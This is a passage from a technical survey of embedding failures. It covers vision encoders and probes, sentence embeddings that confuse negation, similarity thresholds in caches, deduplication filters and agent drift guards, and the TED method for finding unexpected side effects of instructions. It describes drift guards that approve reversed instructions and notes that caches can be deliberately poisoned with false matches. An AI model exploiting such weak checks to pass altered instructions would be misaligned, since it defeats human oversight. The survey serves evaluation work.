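Researchers can test more directly whether information is missing by training a probe, a simple classifier, on an encoder's frozen output. If the probe can predict whether two circles overlap, the output contains that information. If a multimodal language model that uses the same encoder still gets the question wrong, it received the information but failed to use it.

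In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers with those of probes on their image features for two very simple tasks. The tasks were to say whether two circles overlapped and how many times two lines in a chart crossed (zero, one or two). Phi-3.5, which uses CLIP, answered 73.2% of the circle questions and 33.1% of the line questions correctly, where guessing gives 50% and 33.3%. A small version of LLaVA-OneVision, which uses a variant of SigLIP, got 83.6% and 37.8%. Probes on the averaged patch features were right at least 99.47% of the time with either encoder. Probes did just as well after the adapter that converts the features for the language model, so the adapter hadn't removed the information.

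The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of images of exactly the same kind. Probes trained on nearly touching circles worked at all distances, but probes trained on circles further apart did poorly on close ones. The encoders clearly kept information about the gap between the circles, but a downstream system might need training on close cases to use it.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, avoided most of this problem by using the encoders' features almost directly. For example, they matched a point in one image to one of four points in another by picking the point whose patch features had the highest cosine similarity to its own. Only the depth task needed a trained readout. They also gave the multimodal models the same questions with a blank image. The table shows the results for CLIP and a language model built on it.

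| Task | Readout from CLIP | Language model, with image | Language model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Say which object is nearer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the image with a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

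On most tasks, the language model did about as well without the picture as with it. The useful features were still present after the adapter and through nearly all of the language model's layers, so they were not lost on the way to an answer. Fu and colleagues also found that DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when they read its features directly, but not on any once they connected it to a language model. This may help explain why adding DINOv2 features to LLaVA brought only modest gains on CLIP-blind pairs.

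According to *Hidden in plain sight*, only the adapter in these models was trained on images, while the language model stayed frozen. The language model's poor use of the features is therefore less surprising. However, *Hidden in plain sight* also reports similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the parts together. In its experiments, fine-tuning only the language model helped more than fine-tuning only the encoder or only the adapter.

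*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) compared probes on the encoder and the adapter with the model's final answers. For LLaVA-1.5, the encoder probe identified dog breeds 91.9% of the time, while the model's answers were right 19.9% of the time. For counting up to four objects, the probe was right 93.0% of the time and the model 81.0%. Spatial relations seemed to be an exception. A probe for whether one object was above, below, left or right of another reached only 50.2%, while the model's answers reached 63.0%. A larger LLaVA-1.5 reached 74.0%. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that CLIP's encoder loses spatial information and that the language model partly makes up for it.

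Their own figures indicate instead that the probe missed some of the information in the encoder's features. A language model can't add information about where the objects in a particular picture are. LLaVA-1.5's language model can't have relied on typical arrangements either, because it scored 25.6% without the image, about the same as guessing. The extra accuracy must have come from the encoder's features. The probe used the average of all the patch tokens, which discards their order and with it much of the evidence about position. This fits Li and colleagues' results, in which averaged patches did much worse than patches in order.

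A successful probe is much stronger evidence that information is present than a failed probe is that it is absent. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders and compared each probe with 1,000 others trained on shuffled answers, to show what a probe could score by chance. When a probe did no better than chance, the study concluded only that averaged features allowed little recovery, not that the information was absent.

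### Why the information goes unused

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that the gap between features and answers arises because vision language models (VLMs, another name for multimodal language models) compare images largely by naming what is in them, and do badly when there is no name. They divided points on photographed objects into those with a common name, such as a bicycle pedal, and those without one, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. The model again had to match a point in one image to one of four in another. On named points, Qwen3-VL 8B's best score was 65.3%, close to the 68.6% from a direct readout of its internal features. On unnamed points, it scored 47.9%, against 61.6% for the readout.

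Drawings of simple shapes gave a larger difference. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched familiar shapes such as stars 97.3% of the time. On random squiggles it scored 29.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the readout scored 74.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, as the model made up descriptions that didn't fit. The readout figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best, but this can't account for a 45-point gap.

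The researchers then taught the smaller model names for the squiggles, using pictures that didn't involve matching. Names of ordinary objects raised its score from 29.0% to 86.0%, and even random strings of letters and digits raised it to 62.8%. After direct training on 1,000 matching problems, it scored 98.7% on new squiggles and 99% on simple mazes, a kind of shape it had never trained on, but 63% on the most complex mazes. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a shortcut the models learned in training, not from a limit of their design.

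Other studies find that some information is lost and some is only unused, even within one model. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers fine-tuned its SigLIP encoder along with the language model. The original SigLIP did better on all six tasks than the fine-tuned encoder, measured after the adapter. On matching object parts, the original scored 41.6 and the fine-tuned encoder 36.9, while the best features inside the language model reached 46.1. The language model can't restore what the encoder has lost, but it can combine the remaining features into something easier to use. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) also conclude, from experiments on three CLIP-based models, that a strong language model can make up for weak visual features.

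Liu and colleagues also report that on 33.3% of questions about art style, the language model contained the information for a correct answer but did not give one. Some of these cases could be luck, since each question has only two options. *Seeing but Not Believing* found similar evidence with a different method, tracking which parts of the image models attended to. The models' deeper layers often focused on the right region even when the answer was wrong, and highlighting that region improved accuracy in four model families without retraining.

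### When an encoder's confusion reaches the downstream system

Taken together, these experiments suggest that a confused pair is likely to cause an error downstream if four conditions hold:

- The downstream system uses the embedding that the search compared, or other parts of the encoder's output that are just as close together.
- It has no other source for the missing detail, such as a second encoder.
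- The remaining difference is too small to stand out from unrelated variation, or the system hasn't learned to use it.
- The two inputs call for different outputs.

A program that searches photographs with CLIP's summary vectors usually meets the first two conditions, and CLIP's score of 1.9% on left and right is an example of the failure that can result. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't meet the first condition, because it uses patch tokens. Image generators often don't fully meet it either. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes a vector for every position in the caption, so two captions with almost the same summary vector may still differ clearly in their other vectors. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also gets information about the caption from a T5 encoder.

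An evaluator with access to the model can check the third condition by training a probe on exactly the features the downstream system receives. If the probe succeeds and the system fails, the features contain the information but the system isn't using it. If both fail, the encoder may have lost the information, but a probe that keeps the order of the patches might still find it.

Whether the information is lost or only unused may not matter much to someone who only wants to find failures. A user who asks for eight chairs and gets four has the wrong picture whether the encoder lost the number or the generator didn't use it. Most of MultiMon's caption pairs led to at least one wrong image in the human evaluation, even though their embeddings weren't identical. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also got large numbers wrong, although its CLIP embedding contained information about their size. Theoretical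 guarantees that information survives, like the one for language models, don't help a user if the system doesn't use that information.

This argument supports using the search to find candidates for testing, but not treating a confused pair as proof of failure. If the error depends on how a system uses the encoder's output, a result for one system may not hold for another with the same encoder. An evaluator who found CLIP's left/right confusion and assumed that LLaVA-1.5 shared it would have been wrong about more than 90% of the photograph pairs in What'sUp's left/right tests. Each category of failure therefore needs testing on the system that people will use.

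The distinction matters more when choosing a repair. Li and colleagues changed only how LLaVA-1.5 chose its words, favouring answers that became more likely when the image was present. This raised its MMVP score by about 6 points, roughly as much as adding a second image encoder had. A developer who assumed that CLIP had lost the details might have replaced the encoder without trying this simpler fix.

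## Sentence embeddings: negation, word overlap and automated similarity checks

When a search engine ranks texts by their sentence embeddings, the person or language model reading the results can still reject a bad match. Other systems act on the similarity score alone:

- A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one.
- A deduplication filter removes a document from training data when it is too similar to another document.
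- A drift guard in an agent system, where a language model carries out a task over many steps, approves a rewritten instruction when it is similar enough to the original.

The whole downstream system is then a rule such as $\cos(f(x),f(y))\ge\tau$, where $f$ is the encoder and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. A trained probe can sometimes use the small difference between two close embeddings, but this rule can't, because its only input is the similarity score. Two texts that need different treatment therefore cause an error if their similarity reaches the threshold.

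Changing the threshold doesn't always help. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) sets out the reason for caches. Suppose a stored answer is right for the question $q^+$ and wrong for $q^-$, and $k$ is the question it was written for. If

$$\cos(f(k),f(q^-))\ge\cos(f(k),f(q^+))$$

then every threshold that accepts $q^+$ also accepts $q^-$.

### A sentence and its negation

Negation often produces this situation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares two headlines, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The table shows five encoders' similarity scores for the first headline paired with the second and for the first headline paired with its negation.

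| Encoder | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-large | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With gte-base, a threshold of 0.90 would reject the paraphrase and accept the negation, and 0.80 would accept both. Cao tested four more encoders on these headlines, and all four scored the negation higher than the paraphrase.

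To find out how common this is, Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and negated the first sentence of each. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, eight encoders on average placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. Partners in this range are only roughly equivalent and can differ in important details, so this figure is not an error rate. The encoders therefore place a sentence about as close to its negation as to a sentence on the same topic that gets some details wrong. For pairs rated above 0.8, which are close to true paraphrases, the negation was closer in 22.75% of cases. For unrelated pairs, rated below 0.2, it was closer in 99.27%.

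Cao also found that the embeddings contain more information about negation than the cosine similarity reflects. The similarity is a sum with one term for each of the embedding's numbers. For a sentence $x$, a paraphrase $p$ and a negation $n$, the $k$-th number contributes

$$v_k=\frac{x_kp_k}{\lVert x\rVert\lVert p\rVert}-\frac{x_kn_k}{\lVert x\rVert\lVert n\rVert}$$

to the gap between the paraphrase's score and the negation's. Cao averaged $v_k$ over a set of examples and gave more weight to the numbers with the highest averages, leaving the encoder unchanged. On a harder test with antonyms and double negatives, where guessing gives 33.3%, weights learned from 200 of the test's own examples raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7%. Weights learned from simple negations raised it by only 2.4 points, so much of the larger gain may be specific to how that test was written.

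MultiMon found the same weakness in CLIP's text encoder, and it also affects encoders that match text with sound. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that two such models placed a negated query at least as close to its positive version as to a paraphrase. The models' rankings of audio clips had the same fault.

### Sentence Smith's controlled edits

Adding "not" tests only one kind of change. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of five kinds of edit. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph, and turns the result back into a sentence. The program keeps the new sentence only if a model trained to detect contradictions classifies it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence.

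An encoder makes an error if it places the original at least as close to the edited sentence as to a paraphrase. The table shows the error rates across 29 encoders.

| Edit | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "near the contaminated watering holes" → "far from the contaminated water hole" | 31.0% |
| Negation | "you need to get somebody like Warren" → "you don't need to get somebody like Warren" | 29.2% |
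| Role swap | "The snake bites the tiger" → "The tiger bites the snake" | 20.8% |
| Removed detail | "The reason for the crash is not known" → "The reason for the crash was known" | 10.3% |
| More general word | "snake" → "animal" | 8.7% |

The figures for the last two edits are hard to interpret. Removing a detail or using a more general word seldom contradicts the original, so the filter discards most ordinary cases and keeps unusual ones. In the crash example, the detail the program removed was the word "not". Some edits also garble the text, as when the minister David Willetts becomes "David Blankts". Garbling makes the edited sentence less similar to the original, so the encoders might make more errors on clean edits. Two annotators who checked 200 pairs agreed that nearly all the edits changed the meaning.

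The encoders' ranking on MTEB, a standard collection of general embedding tests, correlated only moderately with their ranking here (0.54). The encoder with the best MTEB score came 19th out of the 29.

The choice of paraphrase mattered more than the kind of edit. Li and colleagues took sentences from two datasets and applied the edits in similar proportions to both. Paraphrases in the first dataset reuse most of the original's words, with an average overlap of 0.90. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases in the second, where the average overlap is 0.40. The encoder LaBSE placed the paraphrase closer to the original than it placed the edited sentence 97.3% of the time on the first dataset and 55.3% on the second. An encoder that mostly measured shared words would show the same drop, because a reworded paraphrase shares few words with the original and a negated copy shares nearly all of them.

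### The word-overlap confounder

Frias (2026) audited similarity thresholds for this problem in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. In pairs that followed this pattern, reversals had an average overlap of 0.715 with the original, and faithful restatements had 0.062.

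Frias compared how far an embedding moved when a sentence's meaning was reversed and when the sentence was restated, using 20 sentences and nine encoder configurations. The reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons, and the restatement moved it 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. But the reversals also shared far more words with the original sentences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that encoders can't represent a reversal, though Frias at first treated it as a main finding.

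A fair test needs reversals and restatements that have the same word overlap with the original sentence. Frias therefore wrote four versions of each original. In the following invented example, the original is "Delete the log files after each run".

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | "Delete the log files after every run" | "Once a job finishes, erase its records" |
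| Opposite instruction | "Keep the log files after each run" | "Once a job finishes, its records must stay in place" |

Each sentence in the high-overlap column shares six words with the original, out of eight distinct words across the pair, for an overlap of 0.75. The sentences in the other column share no words with the original. The natural comparison is between the bottom-left and top-right sentences, while the balanced comparison is between the two sentences in the same column.

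With overlap balanced, the result changed direction, and the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. Each comparison was an average for one configuration, task and level of overlap. Frias also calculated the probability that a same-meaning pair scores higher than an opposite-meaning pair, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the encoder always ranks them wrongly. For natural comparisons, the probability was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases and at most 0.04 in the others. For balanced comparisons, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The same encoders distinguished high overlap from low overlap almost perfectly, with values of at least 0.975.

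The balanced test has only 80 pairs, all written by one language model and labelled by one annotator, so the figures for individual encoders are uncertain. But the change from 180 out of 180 to 7 out of 36 is much too large to be due to chance. Most of these encoders are sensitive to a reversal of meaning, but far more sensitive to a change of wording.

### What this means for searching a corpus

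A search for high-similarity pairs can have the same problem. If similarity mostly follows shared words, the top-ranked pairs will mostly be sentences that differ by a word or two. Negations, swapped roles and changed numbers will be common because they require only small changes in wording. Confused sentences that share few words would rank much lower, even if the confusion mattered just as much to users. When Frias collected the most similar pairs from the test texts, only 20% to 40% were wrong matches, so a search still needs its reference to remove the rest.

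The errors that a search finds are real even if word overlap explains them. People do reverse a sentence's meaning with small edits, and a system with a fixed similarity threshold will approve such pairs. But word overlap makes the cause of the errors harder to identify. A systematic failure named "negation" might mean that the encoder ignores negation, or only that changing any one word has little effect on the embedding. MultiMon's success rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because a harmless edit to "A table set for dinner" might also keep the similarity above 0.88.

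Comparing negation with a control edit of the same size would help. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" into sentences. They then measured how much the distributions of similarity to the original overlapped for the two edits, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for no difference. On short English sentences from the web, the overlap was 0.36 for LaBSE and 0.95 for MPNet. On sentences of all lengths, LaBSE's overlap rose to 0.56, since one word matters less in a long sentence.

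LaBSE therefore does respond to "not" itself. The MPNet result is harder to trust because adding a single word sometimes gave a similarity near −1, which would be strange for a working sentence encoder. The program also inserted words at random positions, so many test sentences were ungrammatical. But the method needs no labels. An evaluator could apply it to any category a search finds by checking whether the suspect edit moves the embedding more than a harmless edit of the same size.

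### Similarity thresholds in agent systems

Frias also examined thresholds in actual software, including LlamaIndex and LangChain, two toolkits for building applications on language models.

| Component | Threshold | What the score decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production system | 0.60 | Whether a rewrite still gives the same instruction |
| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | Whether an answer is correct |
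| Semantic cache | 0.80 | Whether to reuse a stored answer |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | Whether a document is redundant |

The drift guard caught none of 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. In one, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer the drug, and the pair had a similarity score of 0.9608. All 56 scored at least 0.832, well above the threshold of 0.60. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, and so every rewrite in the test.

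A stricter threshold would not have fixed the guard. Frias compared thresholds by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad rewrites caught and the share of good ones approved. Guessing gives 0.5, and no threshold exceeded 0.58, even when Frias chose it using the test data. The guard's scores were worst at separating faithful rewrites from those that changed a quantity or weakened an obligation, such as "must" becoming "should". Their performance on negations was closer to chance. A developer who tested only for missing "nots" would overlook the guard's weakest points.

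On Frias's texts, the LlamaIndex evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. When two documents disagreed, the LangChain filter dropped one as redundant 20% to 90% of the time. None of the four test suites that Frias checked included two texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, which may be why developers had not noticed these failures.

None of the obvious repairs worked reliably. Frias switched to the encoder that had done best in the balanced test, but its balanced accuracy was below 0.5 on the drift guard's texts, where reversals again shared more words with the original than restatements did. A rule that combined similarity and word overlap reached 0.750 on one set of instructions, but only 0.533 on a set written in a separate session. Replacing the encoder with a model trained to detect contradictions gave a similar drop. The second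 set had only 40 rewrites, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a team that had tested the combined rule only on its own examples would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

### Wrong answers from semantic caches

Caches provide the largest measurements of how often a similarity threshold fails. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries through a cache that started empty. They counted a reused answer as wrong if the dataset's labels put the old and new questions in different groups. For example, "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" are similar questions that need different answers.

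| Threshold | Chat: answers reused | Chat: wrong answers | Search: answers reused | Search: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Raising the similarity threshold for reusing an answer reduces wrong answers mainly because fewer answers are reused. For chat prompts, about 7% of reused answers were wrong at thresholds of both 0.97 and 0.99. For search queries, the share fell from 17% to 13%. These error rates are probably too high, because a blinded human check found many incorrect labels among the most similar questions. Incorrect labels could also explain why the share for chat prompts didn't fall.

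*TweakLLM* (2025) reports a comparable figure for Quora questions. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of reused answers would not have addressed the user's question. People can also create such false matches deliberately to make a cache give other users a wrong answer.

One remedy is to have a second model check the new question against the stored answer before the cache reuses it. Xin and Abouelseoud used such a check for similarities between 0.80 and 0.97. Compared with a plain similarity threshold, a perfect checker would have let the cache answer up to 20.6 percentage points more of the chat prompts and 27.9 points more of the search queries, with no more errors. An existing small model gained at most 3.1 points on chat prompts, and on search queries it did worse than the plain threshold at five of the six settings tested. After training on examples from each dataset, it beat the plain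 threshold at all 18 settings across three datasets, by at most 6.9 points. The check took about 33 milliseconds.

Another approach is to learn thresholds from experience. vCache learns a separate threshold for each stored answer and aims to keep errors below a chosen limit. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests it stayed below the limit, but it reused answers for less than 4% of requests because most stored questions didn't recur often enough to learn from. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, 2026) likewise found that vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors its limit allowed, while fixed thresholds exceeded the limit on new streams of queries. Cui's system, which pools evidence across groups of paraphrases, stayed within the limit in every test and reused 40% more answers than vCache on shuffled streams.

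### Near-duplicates in training data

Deduplication filters use similarity on a much larger scale. *SieveIVF* (2026) describes one at Tencent that retrieves pairs of training records whose similarity exceeds a threshold and groups them into sets of duplicates. Before grouping them, the pipeline can also compare other content, such as text extracted from images, so it doesn't have to rely on the threshold alone.

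Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, used GPT-4o to judge whether pairs of web documents with high similarity scores were duplicates. They found that 37.5% of pairs scoring 0.99 or more were not duplicates, nor were 54.5% of pairs scoring between 0.95 and 0.96, just above a commonly used threshold. They argue that a fixed threshold is especially harmful to specialist documents, which resemble one another because they share technical terms.

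Their filter therefore never removes a document for a single match. Each match adds 2 to 8 points, depending on its similarity, and the filter removes a document only if its total exceeds 10. This scoring reduced the false-positive rate from 37.5% to 28.0% in the highest similarity range and from 54.5% to 29.7% just above 0.95. The filter cut the collection from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion, so it presumably still removed many documents wrongly. Even so, models trained on the filtered data did better than models trained without this step.

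What counts as a duplicate also depends on the purpose. *CuraWeb* treats pages that give tax rates for different places as redundant, because they share a template and differ only in the numbers. That may be reasonable for training data, but a cache that treated them as interchangeable would return the wrong tax rate.

Near-duplicates become more common as a collection grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, embedded about 190 million educational web documents from which exact and near-exact copies had already gone. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million and found each document's nearest neighbour. If embeddings were spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the average gap between the nearest neighbour's similarity and 1 would shrink with the number of documents $N$ as

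$$\mathbb{E}[1-\cos]\propto N^{-2/d}$$

With $d=20$, for example, ten times as many documents would shrink the gap by about a fifth. The real gap followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents, but shrank much faster beyond ten million. For a collection of machine-written text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size.

A larger corpus therefore gives a failure search more candidates than you would expect from the growth in the number of pairs alone. The same effect may be harmful for a cache, because each stored question makes it more likely that a new one will have a close neighbour, whether or not the stored answer fits. Kazdan and colleagues measured closeness without checking whether the neighbours meant the same thing. They used EmbeddingGemma, and *CuraWeb* found that more than a third of the pairs this encoder scored above 0.99 were not duplicates.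 Some of the growth in close neighbours therefore probably comes from documents that the encoder confuses.

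## TED: comparing what instructions do to a language model with what people expect

People often steer language models with subjective words such as "enthusiastic" or "witty", and expect each word to change the writing in certain ways. An enthusiastic article, for example, should be livelier but no less honest. Jones and colleagues built TED ("thesaurus error detector") to find words that change a model's writing in ways people don't expect. TED looks for pairs of instructions that a model treats as nearly the same although they differ in meaning, much as its forerunner MultiMon did with captions.

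In TED, a phrase's "operational semantics" is the way a model adjusts its output when the phrase is in the prompt. This can differ from the definition the same model would give for the phrase. A model that defines "enthusiastic" correctly might still exaggerate when someone tells it to write enthusiastically.

### Turning an instruction into an embedding

A sentence encoder would embed "enthusiastic" according to how people use the word, so the embedding wouldn't show what the word does to a particular model's writing. TED derives an embedding from the model's own outputs instead:

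1. The model answers 100 ethical questions, such as "Why is it okay for a company to test its products on animals?"
2. It edits each answer to be more enthusiastic.
3. TED takes a plain prompt, which asks for an edit without saying what kind, and computes how the embedding of one token in it (the word "Edit") would have to change to make the enthusiastic version more likely.

The third step uses a gradient. Write $e$ for the embedding of "Edit" in the plain prompt and $o_w$ for the text that the model wrote when the prompt contained the phrase $w$. For a small shift $\Delta$ in the embedding,

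$$\log p(o_w\mid e+\Delta)\approx\log p(o_w\mid e)+\Delta\cdot\nabla_e\log p(o_w\mid e)$$

Among all shifts of the same small length, the one that points along the gradient raises the probability of the enthusiastic text the most. The gradient is therefore an estimate of the change inside the model that would have the same effect as adding the word. Averaging it over the 100 questions gives the embedding of the phrase:

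$$e_{\text{op}}(w)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\nabla_{e_i}\log p(o_{w,i}\mid e_i)$$

This is a rough estimate, because a gradient describes only small shifts and adding a word to the prompt may be a large one. But Jones and colleagues found that the gradients for one phrase were similar across different questions, so the average isn't just noise. The calculation needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't run TED on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

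### Two thesauruses

TED compares every two phrases by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and sorts the results into three classes:

$$t_{\text{llm}}(w_1,w_2)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\cos(e_{\text{op}}(w_1),e_{\text{op}}(w_2))\ge\tau_{\text{sim}}\\-1&\text{if }\cos(e_{\text{op}}(w_1),e_{\text{op}}(w_2))<\tau_{\text{dis}}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The result is the model's operational thesaurus, which lists pairs of phrases that have similar or dissimilar effects on its output. The thresholds $\tau_{\text{sim}}$ and $\tau_{\text{dis}}$ were 0.93 and −0.1 for Mistral 7B, and 0.98 and −0.5 for Llama 3 8B. Jones and colleagues made the thresholds as extreme as they could while still keeping some pairs, so TED tests only the most similar and most dissimilar pairs, just as MultiMon tests only its top 150.

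The reference is a second thesaurus that records what people expect. For each pair, annotators imagined someone editing a text to be more $w_2$ and ending up with one that is more $w_1$. They labeled this result expected (1), unexpected (−1) or neither (0). A failure is a pair on which the two thesauruses disagree and neither gives 0.

| | People expect the change | People don't expect the change |
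|---|---|---|
| Similar effects on the model | No failure | Unexpected side effect: a request for "light-hearted" text makes it insulting |
| Dissimilar effects on the model | Inadequate update: a request for "thorough" text doesn't make it detailed | No failure |

An unexpected side effect is an erroneous agreement between two instructions. An inadequate update is the reverse, a pair of phrases that people consider alike but the model separates. MultiMon has no counterpart to inadequate updates.

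The order of the two words matters in the question put to people. Asking for "intelligent" text might always make it more engaging, even if asking for "engaging" text doesn't make it more intelligent. TED uses cosine similarity, which is the same in both orders, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness.

Ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied the labels after passing a test to screen out random and AI-written answers. Of the 27,084 possible pairs, they labelled only the 1,260 that an operational thesaurus had marked as similar or dissimilar, since no other pair could be a failure. Three workers judged each pair, and a label counted only if all three agreed. At the advertised rate of at least 7 cents an answer, the 3,780 judgements would have cost about $265. Jones and colleagues also built a cheaper version of the reference by having GPT-4 predict what people would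 expect.

Many of the workers' "unexpected" labels would be better described as "unwanted", because the workers were instructed to mark a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, for instance by making it insulting or hateful. A worker who knew that jokes often offend people would still have had to label "humorous" and "offensive" as an unexpected pair.

### Testing the pairs on new outputs

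MultiMon's success rate measures only whether new captions have similar embeddings. TED's success rate measures what the model writes. For each pair, the model produces one text with the instruction $w_2$ and one without it, and GPT-4 judges which of the two is more $w_1$. Over $k=100$ prompts,

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{GPT-4 finds the text written with }w_2\text{ more }w_1\big]$$

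GPT-4 receives the two texts in random order, and a tie counts against TED. An instruction that didn't affect the quality being compared would score about 50%, or less with many ties. For inadequate updates, the test counts how often the text written with $w_2$ is *less* $w_1$ than the plain one.

Jones and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, output editing, the model revised its answers to 100 new ethical questions. This experiment used 210 phrases, 27 of them from the list of principles for Claude's behaviour (its "constitution") that Anthropic published in 2023. In the second, inference steering, the model wrote blog posts, memos and other pieces on topics such as remote work, with 132 phrases suited to such requests. The phrase embeddings still came from the edited ethical answers, so this experiment also tests whether the embeddings apply to a different kind of writing.

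The baseline uses the same labels but ignores the operational thesaurus. For side effects, it picks pairs at random from those that people labelled unexpected. The table shows average success rates with the human labels. Each average covers 30 pairs unless the table gives a smaller number.

| Experiment | Model | Side effects: TED | Side effects: baseline | Inadequate updates: TED | Inadequate updates: baseline |
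|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 44.0% | 30.4% (11 pairs) | 10.9% |
| Editing | Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 43.2% | 61.5% (2 pairs) | 14.1% |
| Steering | Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 36.6% | 29.8% (11 pairs) | 6.6% |
| Steering | Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 48.1% | 28.0% (3 pairs) | 12.2% |

On side effects, the baseline's pairs score slightly below 50%, as you would expect if most instructions had no bad effect of the kind tested. TED's pairs score far above that with both models, and nearly as well in steering as in editing. With GPT-4's labels, TED averaged between 62.7% and 75.5%, and the baseline between 31.6% and 51.9%.

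With the human labels, 57% of Llama 3's side effects had a success rate of at least 90% in editing, and the share was the same in steering. For the baseline's pairs, the shares were 7% in editing and 10% in steering. The paper's introduction reports 23% against 0% for steering, but its results tables list those figures under editing with GPT-4's labels. For steering with those labels, the tables give 40% and 7%.

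The paper understates the uncertainty in its averages. It gives an error of 0.6 points for the 85.6%, which would be right if the 3,000 comparisons were independent, but they come from only 30 pairs. The variation between pairs implies a standard error of about 3 points. The pairs also overlap. "Humorous" or "quirky" is the instruction in 21 of the 30, so the 85.6% mostly measures how Llama 3 responds when told to be humorous or quirky. In steering, the same two words account for 17 of the 30 pairs. None of this could explain a gap of 30 points or more, but TED found fewer distinct problems than pairs.

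TED did badly on inadequate updates. Its success rate was about 30%, so the instruction usually had the effect people expected. For example, TED flagged "scholarly" as an instruction that wouldn't make Mistral's writing more formal, but GPT-4 found the scholarly version more formal in 99 of 100 comparisons. Llama 3 had a higher rate in editing, 61.5%, but that is the average of only two pairs. In one, asking for "not preachy" text failed to make it more scholarly, and in the other, asking for "accurate" text failed to make it more streamlined. Few users would mind either failure. The baseline did even worse, so low similarity is somewhat informative, but an evaluator who relied on it would mostly get false alarms.

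The embeddings limit the number of judgements GPT-4 has to make. Jones and colleagues could have had GPT-4 compare texts for all 27,084 pairs, but at 100 prompts per pair this would have taken 2.7 million judgements. The similarity search reduced this to 3,000 for each set of 30 pairs.

### Editing with phrases from a constitution

Output editing imitates a step in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training models with less human feedback. The model answers a question, edits its answer to follow a principle from the constitution, and trains on the edited version. If editing toward a principle has a side effect, training on the edits could make that side effect part of the model's normal behaviour. Feedback from another AI system might not catch it, because a system that associates enthusiasm with exaggeration could rate exaggerated text highly for being enthusiastic.

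The paper's main example is "value of freedom", a phrase taken from the constitution. When Mistral edited its answers to support this value, GPT-4 found them more manipulative in 85% of comparisons and more unethical in 63%. This example comes from the list based on GPT-4's labels, and the rest of that list is less worrying. TED also flagged "unethical" as a side effect of "value of equality", "value of humility", "discourage cruelty" and "life, liberty, and personal security", but the edited answers for those four phrases were more unethical in only 9% to 17% of comparisons.

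The human-labelled list for Mistral has seven pairs in which the instruction is freedom, equality, brotherhood or "life, liberty, and personal security". Their success rates average 44%, no higher than we'd expect if the instructions had no effect. The highest rate, 79%, is for answers becoming more "critical", which isn't necessarily a fault.

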